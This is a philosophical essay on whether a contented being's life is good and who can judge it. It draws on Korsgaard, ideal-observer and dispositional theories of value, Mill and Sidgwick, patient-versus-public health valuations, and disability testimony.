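In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard describes a point of view that even a creature without considered values can have. She begins with things that have a function. A whetstone is good for a knife because it keeps the knife able to cut, though the knife has no point of view. Food and health are good for an animal in a similar way, because they keep it alive and able to reproduce. But an animal also perceives the world, finds some things attractive and others unpleasant, and acts accordingly. It pursues as ends the things that keep it functioning well, so they become good from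 its own point of view. We judge its life by looking at those things as if through its eyes. A farmer's reasons for valuing a cow's life don't make that life good for the cow.

A creature can be wrong about its own good. Humans evolved to crave salt and fat in times of plenty, to prepare for lean times that many of us now never face. Korsgaard thinks satisfying these cravings does us no good when it damages our health. Following Aristotle, she also thinks pleasure is a perception of the good rather than the good itself. She counts pleasure in one's own healthy condition as part of the good too, but not pleasure in the wrong things.

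McTaggart's oyster does modestly well by this standard if its faint pleasure comes from feeding and good health. Korsgaard tentatively suggests that an experience may matter less to a creature if it is unconnected to the rest of that creature's life. In that case, the oyster might benefit even less than we would expect from so faint a pleasure.

The engineered mind is a problem for her account. Its bliss doesn't track its condition, so it would feel just as ecstatic if the machinery sustaining it were about to fail. It also does nothing, so it isn't an animal in her sense. Her account therefore seems to imply that its pleasure may do it no good. That is odd for a theory that begins from the creature's own point of view, because to this mind nothing could seem better. It would be more natural to say that pleasure can be good from a creature's point of view even when the pleasure has no function.

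But a being's considered values can't be all that decides how well its life goes either. Suppose an engineer builds a mind that is in constant agony and firmly believes that agony is the best life there is. Its life goes well by its own considered values, yet we would surely do it a favour by stopping the pain, even though it would object on principle. So a being's feelings help to determine how well its life goes, whatever it thinks of them.

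A being's authority over its own welfare doesn't extend to everything else. A contented tyrant can be right that his life is pleasant and still be wrong to think the world is lucky to have him.

### Important to whom?

Korsgaard doesn't think impersonal value exists, so she doubts that anyone could have authority over it. On her view, all value is "tethered" to creatures, so anything good must be good for some creature, and anything important must be important to some creature. If someone says that humans are more important than oysters, we should ask to whom. We are more important to ourselves, but an oyster's condition presumably matters more to the oyster than ours does. In *Precis of Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2022) again says that there is no standpoint from which we could rank the creatures for whom things are good.

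When Korsgaard presented these ideas in lectures, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski asked whether it would make a difference if humans were more important to God. Korsgaard replied that God would then be one more party to whom humans mattered, and that we would need a further argument to show that they mattered more in an absolute sense.

Korsgaard isn't a relativist, however. She thinks something would be absolutely good if it were good from every point of view, and that "there is no difference between being absolute and being relative to everyone". Relieving an oyster's pain could be absolutely good if everyone who can think about value had reason to want it. By the same reasoning, human welfare could be absolutely more important than an oyster's only if it mattered more even from the oyster's point of view. She thinks nobody would believe this without also believing that human good is the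 purpose of the whole world.

A world that contains only McTaggart's oyster has something in it that is good for someone, unlike an empty world. But if all value is tethered, we can call the oyster's world better only if it is better for somebody. Nobody exists in the empty world to be worse off, and the oyster would have no level of welfare there, not even zero. Korsgaard can therefore say that the oyster's life is good for the oyster, but it is hard to see how she could say that the oyster's existence makes the world better.

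This restriction also applies outside imaginary worlds. Suppose one policy leaves a human with 100 units of welfare and a dog with 5, and another leaves the human with 99 and the dog with 50. Most people would think the second outcome is better. Korsgaard can't say this, because what is good for the human and what is good for the dog don't add up to something that is good for anyone. She accepts that her view rules out such sums and doesn't let us rank two outcomes when the goods in them go to different creatures. The good can then justify only changes that make nobody worse off. She grants that some people find this hard to accept.

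Lee's mind Unhappy, which is always in pain, makes the restriction look worse. A world that contains only Unhappy seems plainly worse than an empty one. Korsgaard could answer that anyone able to create Unhappy has a decisive reason not to, because of what its life would be like from its own point of view, and that this reason doesn't require us to rank worlds. That is a good answer for someone who has the choice, but suppose a woman learns that such a mind exists where nobody can ever reach it. She has no decision to make, but it would be natural for her to think that things are worse than she had supposed. If she is right, there is impersonal value after all, although it depends on how things are for someone.

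Korsgaard suspects that people believe in impersonal value because it lets them claim that humans matter more than other animals. That may be true of some people, but one can believe in impersonal value and still think that an oyster's pleasure adds exactly as much to it as an equal human pleasure.

### An impartial observer

Comparing two whole worlds requires a judge who belongs to neither. Roderick Firth described one in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). On his theory, to call something good or right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once. It has no personal stake and no passions directed at particular people, and it is consistent and otherwise normal. Kawall notes that philosophers have read both David Hume and Adam Smith as holding theories of this type.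 He also stresses that on such theories actions are right because the observer would favour them, and are not right independently of that reaction.

Firth's theory removes the most common reasons for distrusting a judge, ignorance and bias. It also explains how people can really disagree. If "the alien's life is good" only meant that the speaker approves of it, a human who denied it and an alien who asserted it could both be correct. On Firth's theory, they are making opposite claims about the same observer, so they can't both be right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that the theory can account for genuine disagreement because it ties value to reactions without letting the truth vary from speaker to speaker.

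The ideal observer would judge the man who laughs and sings better than Smith's spectator does, because it would imagine his cheerfulness as vividly as his loss and wouldn't mistake its own horror for his. It would also know exactly how the oyster's mild pleasure feels, and why the alien cares whether a vibration comes a year early.

Whether the ideal observer would approve depends on what it cares about, because knowledge alone doesn't produce a reaction. Firth has taken away its personal interests and particular attachments, so whatever it still cares about has to come from the requirement that it be "otherwise normal". A normal human who knew everything would be moved by love and would probably think that the happy being lacks something. An alien philosopher with the same theory would imagine a normal alien, which might approve of the sequences and consider love a waste of time. If we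 drop the requirement, ideal observers could vary as much as minds can, and it would be hard to find anything they would all react to in the same way.

We could specify that the observer is benevolent and wants every being's life to go well. But to know what benefits the happy being, it would already need a theory of welfare, which benevolence can't supply. Bernard Williams objected more broadly, rejecting the idea that such an observer could tell humans what to care about.

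### What "we" would value

David Lewis (1999) made the reliance on particular minds explicit in *Dispositional theories of value*, a paper from 1989. He proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By "valuing" he meant wanting to want something, so a reluctant smoker, who wants cigarettes but doesn't want to want them, doesn't value them. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as possible. Lewis also asked who "we" are, and whether the happy being's life is good depends almost entirely on the answer.

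The theory is attractive because it explains why values move people and needs only psychological facts. It also allows for error, because we can be wrong about what we would want after imagining something properly. A person who sneers at the alien's work might wish that he cared about such things if he could fully imagine the satisfaction of completing a sequence after 300 years. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes Lewis's name for his position, "subjectivism with bells and whistles".

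If "we" in Lewis's theory means only the speaker, the theory becomes a refined version of judging by one's own values. If it means all humans, love is very probably a value, and so are the alien's sequences if fully informed humans would want to want them. If it also includes the aliens, something is a value only if both humans and aliens would value it under ideal conditions. If humans would then value pleasure, love and music, while the aliens would value pleasure and long sequences, pleasure would be the only value. The larger "we" therefore favors the happy being, because its life would lack nothing of value.

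But if the group grew further to include Chalmers's Vulcans, who feel no pleasure and might not care about it, perhaps nothing would be a value. And no group could include the oyster, because an oyster can't want to want anything, so its life would always be judged by others.

Lewis himself saw a related difficulty. He said that his theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but that it comes "too close for comfort". If a virus made every human permanently indifferent to love, it would be strange for love to stop being a value as a result, so that the happy being no longer lacked anything important even though nothing about it had changed.

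One might reply that "we" refers to people as they actually are, before the virus, so love would still be valuable in the world with the virus even though nobody there would care about it. Michael Smith (1989), in his *Dispositional Theories of Value*, considers a similar reply about justice and finds it unsatisfying. I may dislike the version of myself who doesn't care about justice, but that version dislikes me for caring about it. Each of us judges the other by our own values, and fixing what "we" refers to doesn't show that either of us has better grounds.

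### Coherent and cruel

If values depend on the attitudes of some judge, we need a way to tell good attitudes from bad ones. Most philosophers who take this approach require the attitudes to be well informed and consistent. But a judge can have well-informed, consistent attitudes and still care about very strange things.

In a 1999 discussion of Korsgaard's ethics, Allan Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula. This Caligula aims above all to make other people suffer, knows exactly what their suffering is like, and has aims that fit together perfectly. Sharon Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) discusses him along with other ideally coherent eccentrics, including Parfit's man who cares about his future pains unless they will fall on a Tuesday.

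Street thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values. If Caligula's cruelty really is coherent, he makes no mistake when he tortures people. The alien also makes no mistake in having no interest in love, and it could remain indifferent without any failure of reason even if someone could explain love to it in full. Many readers will welcome the conclusion about the alien and hate the one about Caligula, but they have to accept both if consistency is the only test.

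Street tries to make the result about Caligula less shocking. Actual tyrants usually care about some people, want admiration and deceive themselves, so their cruelty is probably inconsistent with other things they value. A Caligula without any such conflict would hardly resemble a human being, so our reactions to human tyrants may be a poor guide to him. The rest of us would still have excellent reasons to stop him. A reader commenting on a post by the philosophy blogger exapologist (2013) reports that Street also tells us to set linguistic intuitions aside when we consider the case.

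Michael Smith explains why this may not be enough. Someone who loves Leningrad can't sensibly disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin. She might dislike him for it, as Smith says he dislikes people who constantly grin, but she can't think he has made a mistake. If Caligula makes no mistake, our attitude to him is also only dislike, and we should be willing to get rid of it. Smith says he would happily lose his distaste for grinning if someone gave him a method and a motive, but it would be appalling to want to stop minding torture.

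Suppose a woman has to live among aliens who are happy without love, and she finds their lovelessness depressing. A doctor offers her a pill that would remove this reaction and leave her love for her own friends untouched. It would be quite reasonable for her to take it, but not to take a pill that made her indifferent to torture. Her reaction to the aliens therefore seems closer to dislike than to disapproval. This suggests that we can hold a theory on which Caligula deserves condemnation and the aliens do not, though it doesn't prove that love is optional for every possible mind.

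Gibbard thinks that to judge what someone ought to do is, roughly, to plan what to do if one were in that person's situation. On this view, I can consistently say that Caligula ought not to torture anyone, because I can plan not to do it even if I were Caligula and wanted to. I could also plan to go on arranging vibrations if I were the alien. The two plans are consistent, but I would reject torture because of my own values, and Caligula could make the opposite plan.

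At the start of his Tanner Lectures, Gibbard (2007) discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's claim that we mostly reach moral conclusions by intuition rather than by reasoning. If Haidt is right, a demand for consistency can make a creature's intuitions more consistent but won't replace them, so a cruel creature would still be cruel.

It isn't obvious why someone who rejects realism should care so much about consistency. Carlsmith observes that philosophers usually treat moral intuitions as evidence about underlying principles, which they expect to be consistent. This makes sense if there are true principles to discover, but an anti-realist needs another reason to value consistency. One possible reason is that people with inconsistent aims defeat their own purposes, like a man who pays to have a wall built each morning and knocked down each evening. This is a good practical reason for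 the man to make up his mind, but it doesn't give the alien any reason to take an interest in love.

### What a realist can say

A realist thinks that Caligula is wrong. Someone who believes the moon landing was faked can have perfectly consistent beliefs and still be mistaken, because those beliefs don't fit the facts. According to the realist, Caligula's aims fail to fit the facts about what is worth wanting in much the same way, so making them more consistent wouldn't correct them.

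This reply seems to require mysterious facts, but Michael Smith offers a way to convict Caligula by appealing only to principles of reason. Everyone agrees that reason requires something of us when we have ends. If it is desirable for me to reach the top of a hill, and I can reach it by taking the path, then it is also desirable, at least to that extent, for me to take the path. Someone who accepts the first two claims and rejects the third is reasoning badly. Smith suggests that a principle about other people's pain might have the same standing:

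If a person can relieve someone's pain, it is to that extent desirable for them to do so.

He calls it a principle of limited altruism. If it is valid, then Caligula violates a norm of reason, because he knows that his victims are in pain and that he could end it, yet has no desire to do so.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn called the hope for such an argument "the holy grail of moral philosophy". He thought that people who care about the wrong things may just be nasty, without reasoning badly or getting the facts wrong. Smith answers that when we call people malignant, we already accuse them of ignoring good reasons, because otherwise "malignant" would be no more a criticism than "from Berlin". This is a good point about what we mean, but it doesn't show that the principle of limited altruism is valid, and Smith admits that he has given only the form of an answer. He thinks that if no such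 principle is valid, our moral judgements are strictly speaking false, unless we revise what we mean by them.

Even if the principle about pain is valid, it has no bearing on the happy being's indifference to love. The engineered mind can't relieve anyone's pain, and the alien might do so willingly if it met someone suffering. To show that the alien's indifference is a mistake, a realist would need a further principle, perhaps that it is desirable to come to love another person if one can. This is far less obvious than the principle about pain, because we recognise at once that agony gives others a reason to help, but it is doubtful that a contented being has a reason to acquire a new kind of attachment.

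In a lecture, Michael Smith (2018) asks whether any normative standpoints are truly global, applying even to non-humans who are rational agents in exactly the sense that humans are. He thinks some are. The alien would fall under them, but the oyster wouldn't, since it isn't a rational agent. The oyster can't violate a principle of reason, and any truth about its life must concern how good that life is, not how well it reasons.

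Realism doesn't by itself settle whether the happy being's life is good. Sidgwick and Moore were both realists, but Sidgwick thought only pleasure was good in itself. A realist can also tie value to minds because, as Sprigge (1987) points out, an objectively true judgement can be about something subjective. If someone has a toothache, it is objectively true that she has one, though it exists only in her experience. Similarly, a realist can say that the oyster's life is good because of how it feels to the oyster, and that this is true whoever is judging.

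This version of realism avoids much of the conflict between the being's authority and the truth. The being's experience determines how well off it is, and a judge who denies that its pleasure is good for it is mistaken. Korsgaard would reject the further claim that this pleasure makes the world better. But the woman who learns about Unhappy seems right to think that things are worse than she had supposed, and it would be strange if suffering could make the world worse but happiness could never make it better.

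The main objection to realism is that truths which hold whatever anyone values might have nothing to do with what anyone could care about. Suppose it turned out that the best possible thing was a desert full of perfectly square stones. Nobody would want to give up love or happiness to carve them, and it is hard to see what authority this truth would have over us. A realist can reply that the supposition makes no more sense than supposing that seven might turn out to be an even number. That is plausible for square stones. It is less plausible for the disputed question of whether love would be good for a mind that could never want it, where either answer seems possible and neither would change how anyone feels. (Street also argues that evolution gave us our values for reasons unconnected with any independent truth, but that is a challenge to our knowledge of value and not to its authority.)

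### Valuing lives unlike our own

Human judges who rely on human values can be fair to the alien without being realists or impartial observers. They need not prefer lives that resemble their own, because a person can value something in another's life that she would not want in hers. The man who bought the opera ticket dislikes opera, but he acted on his own values because he valued his sister's enjoyment of it.

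Lewis's use of the word "egocentric" illustrates this. According to Nolan, Lewis counted concern for one's family, country or fellow inhabitants of the planet as egocentric. Such concerns start from the person who has them, but they are hardly selfish. Lewis did think they should be fairly local, and complained that even an ethics concerned with the whole of our own world was probably too universal already, and "a betrayal of our particular affections". But other people's concerns can extend further and still be their own.

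Suppose two people consider the alien, whose life is worth 50 units a year by its own standards. Anna wants every creature's life to go well on that creature's terms, so she counts the full 50. Ben cares about other minds to the extent that they resemble his. He rates the alien's resemblance at 0.1, so he counts 5. Both are human and judge entirely by their own values, so any objection to Ben has to be to his valuing resemblance rather than to his using his own values.

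The difference also affects how we imagine another life. Smith's spectator imagines himself in the madman's situation with his own reason intact, and is appalled. He could instead try to imagine the man's afternoon as the man experiences it, with the songs and the laughter. Both use a human imagination, but only the second is about how things are for the man.

Anna doesn't have to welcome every kind of happiness. She can object to Caligula's enjoyment because it depends on the suffering of other people, whose lives she also wants to go well. The happy being's pleasure harms nobody, so she has no such objection to it. She can also think that love is a great good and prefer, other things being equal, a universe that contains some. She can hold this preference without valuing resemblance to herself. Two creatures made of hot gas might have nothing in common with humans except their devotion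 to each other. If she values their love as much as ours, then she cares about love itself, whether or not those who feel it are like her.

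## Whether an outsider can know how good such a life is

Anna counts the full 50 units a year that the alien's life is worth by its own standards. We can stipulate that figure in a thought experiment, but a real judge would need evidence that it is 50 and not 5 or 500, and she has only lived as a human.

### Mill's competent judges

Mill's solution, in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, was to compare two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not because they feel they ought to, that one is more desirable. If they wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other that their nature lets them enjoy, it is also of higher quality. The judges must be equally capable of enjoying both, and if they disagree, the majority's verdict is final. Mill thought that even to learn which of two pains is sharper, we can only ask people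 who have felt both.

Mill was confident that the judges would prefer a human life, since few people would agree to become an animal, even for all the pleasures an animal can have. He held that a dissatisfied Socrates is better off than a satisfied pig, and that if the pig disagrees, it is because it knows only its own side of the question.

Mill's test relies on judges who have experienced both of the things they compare. It works well for two pleasures within one life, such as an evening of chess and a good dinner, but much less well for two ways of living when no creature has tried both. Socrates has never been a pig. He has eaten when he was hungry and dozed in the sun, but he knows only what these pleasures are like for a man who also argues about justice.

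Suppose a surgeon could turn a woman into an oyster for a year and then restore her. She could report on the year only if she remembered it. If she formed memories at the time, she wasn't living as an oyster. If the surgeon added them afterwards, she would remember a long stretch of mild warmth and judge it as someone who likes company and music. Like Smith's spectator, she would be trying to occupy two states at once. She would probably say she never wanted to do it again, but if we had asked her about that on the last day of the oyster year, she wouldn't have understood the question.

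Someone who had spent a year as the engineered mind might beg to return to it. Mill's followers could then say that the ecstasy had ruined her judgement, as Mill said something similar about people who start out loving noble things and sink into idleness. He thought such people don't choose the lower pleasures over the higher, because they have already lost the capacity for the higher ones. He called that capacity "a very tender plant" that easily dies from lack of use.

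A man whose job has left him too tired to read for twenty years may plausibly have lost the capacity for the higher pleasure. But if we said this of everyone who prefers the lower pleasure, we would disqualify them all, and the remaining judges would be unanimous only because we had dismissed the others. We need evidence, other than the preference itself, that someone has lost the capacity. For instance, the man might no longer enjoy his favourite novel even after a month's holiday.

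Mill's explanation of the judges' preference is a bigger problem for his argument. He considered attributing the preference to pride, love of liberty or love of excitement, but decided that a sense of dignity described it best. Someone might refuse to become a contented fool because she would find it degrading, whatever the fool's life feels like. Mill replied that dignity is an essential part of happiness for those who have a strong sense of it. That explains why becoming an oyster would be bad for Socrates, but not why an oyster's life would be bad for the oyster.

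The alien looks like a better candidate for Mill's test, since it can remember and compare. But it can't enjoy friendship, and no human can enjoy a sequence that takes 300 years, so neither is a competent judge of the other's pleasures. If we imagine a hybrid that enjoys both and prefers friendship, we would learn only what is better for hybrids, and the alien could reasonably suspect that the hybrid had only a weak version of the alien's patience.

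### The subject's own verdict

Sidgwick defined pleasure as a feeling that a person apprehends, at least implicitly, as desirable while having it. He thought that "the judgment of the sentient individual is final" about pleasure considered merely as feeling.

The words "merely as feeling" limit the subject's authority to how the feeling feels. A singer who enjoys the praise of flatterers may be wrong about her talent, but no critic can correct her about how pleasant the praise feels. Shaver (2016), in *Sidgwick on Pleasure*, argues that Sidgwick meant only that a pleasure *seems* desirable to whoever feels it, even if they don't believe it is. A Stoic can therefore admit that his pleasure seems desirable and call this an illusion. So the subject is the final authority on how pleasant its feelings are, but not on whether pleasure is worth having or whether its life is good.

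Shaver's reading also makes it easier to apply the definition to the oyster, which has no beliefs but to which a feeling might still seem good. (Sidgwick himself referred to feelings that "intelligent beings" experience, so he may not have had oysters in mind.)

Sidgwick gave good reasons to distrust measuring a creature's pleasure by what it does to get or keep it. Someone lying in a warm bath has what she wants and may feel no urge to do anything. People struggle to escape tickling, though it hurts little or not at all, and exciting pleasures move us more than their intensity would lead us to expect. So an observer who saw the engineered mind do nothing for a thousand years couldn't infer that it felt little pleasure.

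Even if we accept Sidgwick's view that subjects are the final authority on their own pleasure, we still can't compare the pleasures of two subjects. Neither an oyster nor a woman can say how much stronger the woman's pleasure is. Mill would have asked someone who had felt both, but no one has experienced both an oyster's pleasure and a woman's.

### Bats and vampires

In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Nagel argued that imagination can't tell us what a bat's experience is like. He could imagine having webbed arms, hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching insects in his mouth. But this would tell him only what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat, which finds its way around by sonar. He still thought the bat's experience was real, just as human experience would be real even if Martians couldn't imagine it.

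Nagel granted that we can attribute general kinds of experience, such as pain, fear and hunger, to bats, but he thought we couldn't conceive of the specific character these have for the bat. How much this limits our ability to judge how good the bat's life is depends on the correct theory of welfare. A hedonist needs to know only how pleasant the bat's experience is. If Kraut is right that pleasure is just one part of what makes an experience good, we also need to know what the rest of the experience is like. In that case, we could be certain that an alien is content and still have little idea how good its life is.

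L. A. Paul raised a related problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In her example, you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say it is wonderful and you can't understand it until you try. Becoming a vampire would teach you something you can't learn any other way, and it would change what you care about. Paul thinks that becoming a parent is often like this. If so, people can't decide whether to have a child the way they usually suppose, by imagining how it would be for them and comparing that with staying childless.

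Your friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the matter, since becoming vampires may have made them like being vampires. This is a serious problem if you are deciding whether to join them, but less so if you only want to know whether vampires live well. If they are all still delighted with their lives after calm reflection, that is fairly good evidence that their lives are good for them, even if you would hate to live that way now. The alien could give us the same kind of evidence, but the oyster can't, and neither can the engineered mind if it does nothing but feel.

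### Patients and the public

Among humans, we can check whether outsiders and insiders agree, and health economists have done so many times. Health services often measure the benefits of treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. In a method called the time trade-off, economists ask people how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years with an illness. Someone who answers seven values a year with the illness at 0.7. Economists also ask people to mark a point on a scale from the worst imaginable health to the best, or to say what risk of death they would accept for a cure.

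In New Zealand, Wilson, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations*, used the scale, which ran from 0 to 100. They compared how 2,099 injured people rated their own health with how 396 members of the public rated written descriptions of the same states. A standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D, defined each state by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. These are some of the average ratings:

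| State of health | Injured people | Public |
|---|---|---|
| No problems | 85.4 | 96.6 |
| Moderate pain or discomfort only | 81.5 | 73.6 |
| Moderate pain and moderate anxiety | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Moderate problems in all five areas | 54.9 | 41.9 |

The injured people usually gave the higher rating, except for the state with no problems, and the gap tended to be larger for worse states. Wilson and colleagues suggest that injured people who ticked "no problems" five times may have had others that the questionnaire doesn't cover. If so, the two groups were rating slightly different states.

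The researchers mention several other explanations. Patients may adapt to poor health or judge it by a different reference point. Members of the public may also focus too much on what an illness takes away. Someone who imagines being unable to walk, for example, may think of the stairs but forget breakfast, the radio and her sister's visits. The public also found the task difficult. The researchers excluded 964 of 1,360 responses because they were unusable or contained at least two inconsistencies, such as scoring one state below another that was plainly worse.

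Peeters (2011), in *Mind the gap*, combined 30 studies and found that patients valued health states about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than other people did. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations when patients rated their own health, but only 0.14 when they rated a written description, as the other people did. So the difference seems to depend less on having been ill than on rating one's own current state. This might be because people know their own condition better, but Peeters suggests they might also value it more because it is theirs, as they do their possessions. Only six of the 40 comparisons involved patients' own health, and Peeters warns against relying on this contrast.

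Not everyone agrees that there is a gap. Dolders and colleagues combined 78 estimates from 33 articles and gave their result in the title, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*. Peeters thinks they may have gone wrong by treating several estimates from the same people as independent. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspect that most of the difference comes from how researchers measure it. The gap can also reverse. According to *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, people who have had mental health problems may value such states lower than the public does. Outsiders therefore don't always underrate an unfamiliar life, and someone who has never been severely depressed may not realise how bad it is.

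Patients' own views change too. *An experience- and preference-based EQ-5D-3L value set* followed people for 18 months after a fracture and found that they valued mobility, self-care and usual activities quite differently in the early and later phases. We can't use Sidgwick's principle to decide which of their two judgements to believe. A patient may be right in each phase about how he feels at the time, and still be wrong later about how bad the early phase was.

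### Whose valuations to use

Health services have to choose between these sources. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund, uses the public's values. ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* reports that NICE confirmed its adoption of a new set on 27 August 2026. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) derives the set from time trade-offs that a representative sample of the public made for 102 states of health. Sweden's benefits agency prefers values from people who are in the state themselves.

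According to *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden*, the EuroQol Group, which developed the questionnaire, argues that the public's values should count because taxpayers pay for health care. The Swedish agency, by contrast, argues that people with a condition know most about it and that the values should reflect how they adapt to it.

The argument about taxpayers concerns who has the right to decide how to spend the money. Taxpayers could have that right and still be badly mistaken about what it is like to be deaf. The Swedish agency has the better case about knowledge, at least for conditions that leave people able to judge and report how they feel.

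Patients don't always benefit when a health service adopts their higher ratings. Wilson and colleagues recalculated the value of keyhole surgery for colon cancer, whose main advantage in the calculation was a quicker recovery. When they used the injured people's higher rating for moderate problems in all five areas, a slow recovery counted as less bad, so avoiding it was worth less. In one version, the cost of each QALY rose from about $70,000 to about $95,000. The better we think a life is, whether a patient's or the oyster's, the more reason we have to prolong it and the less reason we have to change it.

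### Calling someone happy

Someone who thinks a life is poor may also be reluctant to admit that it feels good. Phillips, Nyholm and Liao tested this in *The Good in Happiness*. They gave each of 182 students one of two stories about a doctor named Richard. In one he treats the wounded for the Red Cross, and in the other he kills prisoners and experiments on them in a Nazi death camp. In both stories he sometimes enjoys the work, is upset by it equally often, and finds it deeply fulfilling. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students' agreement that Richard was happy averaged 4.63 for the Red Cross doctor and 3.54 for the Nazi.

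Readers might have assumed that the Nazi was secretly in turmoil, so in a second experiment 71 students all read the same story, about a gay man named Bruce who had a religious upbringing. Those who thought his way of life was immoral rated his happiness at 3.83 on average, compared with 5.02 among the others. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much distress they thought he felt.

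An earlier experiment by Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe (2011) found that the effect is one-sided. It compared Maria, a hard-working mother, with another Maria who will do anything to climb the social ladder in Los Angeles. When both had pleasant feelings, people were more willing to call the mother happy. When both had unpleasant feelings, people thought the two women equally unhappy. Phillips and colleagues conclude that, in ordinary usage, being happy means feeling good when one ought to.

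Kneer and Haybron argue in a 2023 draft paper, *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, that this conclusion goes too far. They reanalysed a later set of experiments by Phillips and others, whose characters included a nurse who enjoys poisoning children. The wicked characters scored lower than the good ones but still averaged 5.44 out of 7, and two thirds of the people who rated both characters gave them the same score. Some of the others explained that such a person must be sick or deluded.

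Kneer and Haybron then tried to make that explanation less tempting by describing wrongdoing that the character's society accepted. Their 164 participants read about either a cheerful slave owner and a cheerful doctor, or a cruel warrior and a merciful trader. About four in five thought the good man and the bad man were equally happy. Reuter, Messerli and Barlassina, in *Not more than a feeling*, also found that people call someone happy if and only if he is described as feeling good most of the time. Haybron's informal surveys, summarised in *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, suggest that by "a happy *life*" people mean something closer to a life that goes well.

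Most people, then, seem to use "happy" in roughly the thin sense that applies to the happy being. But a sizeable minority may not, and the experiment with Maria suggests how they would go wrong. They might doubt that the engineered mind is "really" happy while immediately accepting that Lee's Unhappy is really in pain. These characters are not much like an oyster, which is neither wicked nor shallow in the way a social climber is. Still, it helps to settle how a life feels before asking whether that is enough to make it good.

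### Lives that outsiders misjudge

The lawyer Harriet McBryde Johnson had a muscle-wasting disease and used a power wheelchair. In "Unspeakable Conversations" (2003), she recalled strangers telling her that they would kill themselves if they had to live like her. She used to explain that she enjoyed her life and took great pleasure in speeding through the streets in her chair.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes uses testimony like this in *The Minority Body* (2016) to argue that a physical disability makes someone different but doesn't by itself make them worse off. It involves real losses, and an unwelcoming society adds others, but she thinks much the same is true of being gay. Many disabled people say that they value being disabled and wouldn't want a cure. Barnes thinks we should believe them unless we have a good reason not to.

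In "Neurodiversity, Epistemic Injustice, and the Good Human Life" (2022), Robert Chapman and Havi Carel argue that people find it hard to see someone as both autistic and flourishing. If an autistic woman says that she is thriving, listeners may decide that she isn't very autistic. If she is obviously autistic, they may decide that she can't be a good judge of how her life is going. Either way, nothing she says can count as evidence that an autistic life can be good.

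We could easily discount the alien's testimony whether or not it can explain why its sequences delight it. If it explains eloquently, we may say that it has a sense of beauty after all and no longer fits the description of the happy being. If it can't explain, we may say that it doesn't know what it is missing.

But some contented people are badly off. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed people who stop wanting what they can't get, modelling them on the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Amartya Sen's best-known example is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, but fewer than 3 per cent of them said that their health was poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers.

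If we dismiss the widows' reports, we may seem to have no grounds for believing Johnson's. Barnes replies that critics who call disabled people's contentment adaptive are assuming that disability is bad, which is what they need to show. In a society that considers homosexuality a misfortune, the same reasoning would let people dismiss every gay man who says he is glad to be gay.

Her reply is convincing because the widows' case is different. Doctors could have examined the widows and found illnesses that hurt them and that food or medicine would relieve. Martha Nussbaum describes women in Andhra Pradesh who didn't think of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise. They then began to demand clean water. Contentment is weak evidence of a good life when it disappears as soon as people learn what else is possible. Johnson knew well how other people lived,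 and her opinion of her own life didn't change.

### From patients to oysters

The injured New Zealanders come close to being Mill's competent judges. Most of them had been healthy a few months earlier, and they shared a language, a country and ordinary pleasures with the people who rated their condition from descriptions. If outsiders are often wrong about a life so close to their own, they could be much more wrong about the alien's. Their error could go in either direction, since the evidence on mental illness suggests that outsiders can also be too optimistic.

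There are fewer reasons to distrust the happy being's contentment than the widows'. Unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes before he called them sour, the oyster never wanted love, and it has no expectations to lower. It also has no hidden illness that will start to hurt. The engineered mind, too, had no earlier wants to give up.

The public tends to focus on what an illness takes away. This habit is especially likely to mislead us here, because the happy being is described by what it lacks. Anyone who hears "no love, no knowledge, no beauty" will think about those absences and may pay little attention to how its days feel. This is a reason to discount some of our first reaction.

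The human cases are not much more help than that in judging the happy being's life. Johnson had friends, a law practice and a taste for argument, and people who adapt to an injury often do so by relying on their families or taking up new interests. Their testimony shows that a life can be good without working legs or the usual kind of conversation, but none of them has lived without all the things that made their lives good, so it can't show that such a life can be good.

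We could ask the alien about its life, but with a real oyster we would have only its nervous system and behaviour to go on, and Sidgwick's bather shows how little behaviour may reveal. Peeters found that health professionals and others close to patients rated health on the simple scale much as the patients did, probably because they had spent time with the patients. An anthropologist who lived among the aliens for forty years might likewise learn to tell which were pleased with their work and which were pretending. She could then give Anna a reasonable estimate of how content they are, though she still wouldn't know what it is like to wait 300 years for the last vibration.

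## Likeness to humans as a basis for judgement

An anthropologist studying the aliens would rely heavily on their likeness to people. If she saw an alien linger over a finished sequence as a carpenter lingers over a finished chair, she might guess that it was pleased, and correct the guess if it proved wrong. But she need not think that the alien's pleasure matters because it resembles a carpenter's.

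People bring human likeness, meaning resemblance or kinship to human beings, into their judgements of other minds in at least four ways:

- as evidence that a mind feels something
- as a ground of loyalty, so that humans may favour other humans because they are fellow humans
- as what makes an experience valuable, so that happiness is worth less the less it resembles ours
- as the unavoidable starting point of human ethics, since humans have only human concerns to begin from

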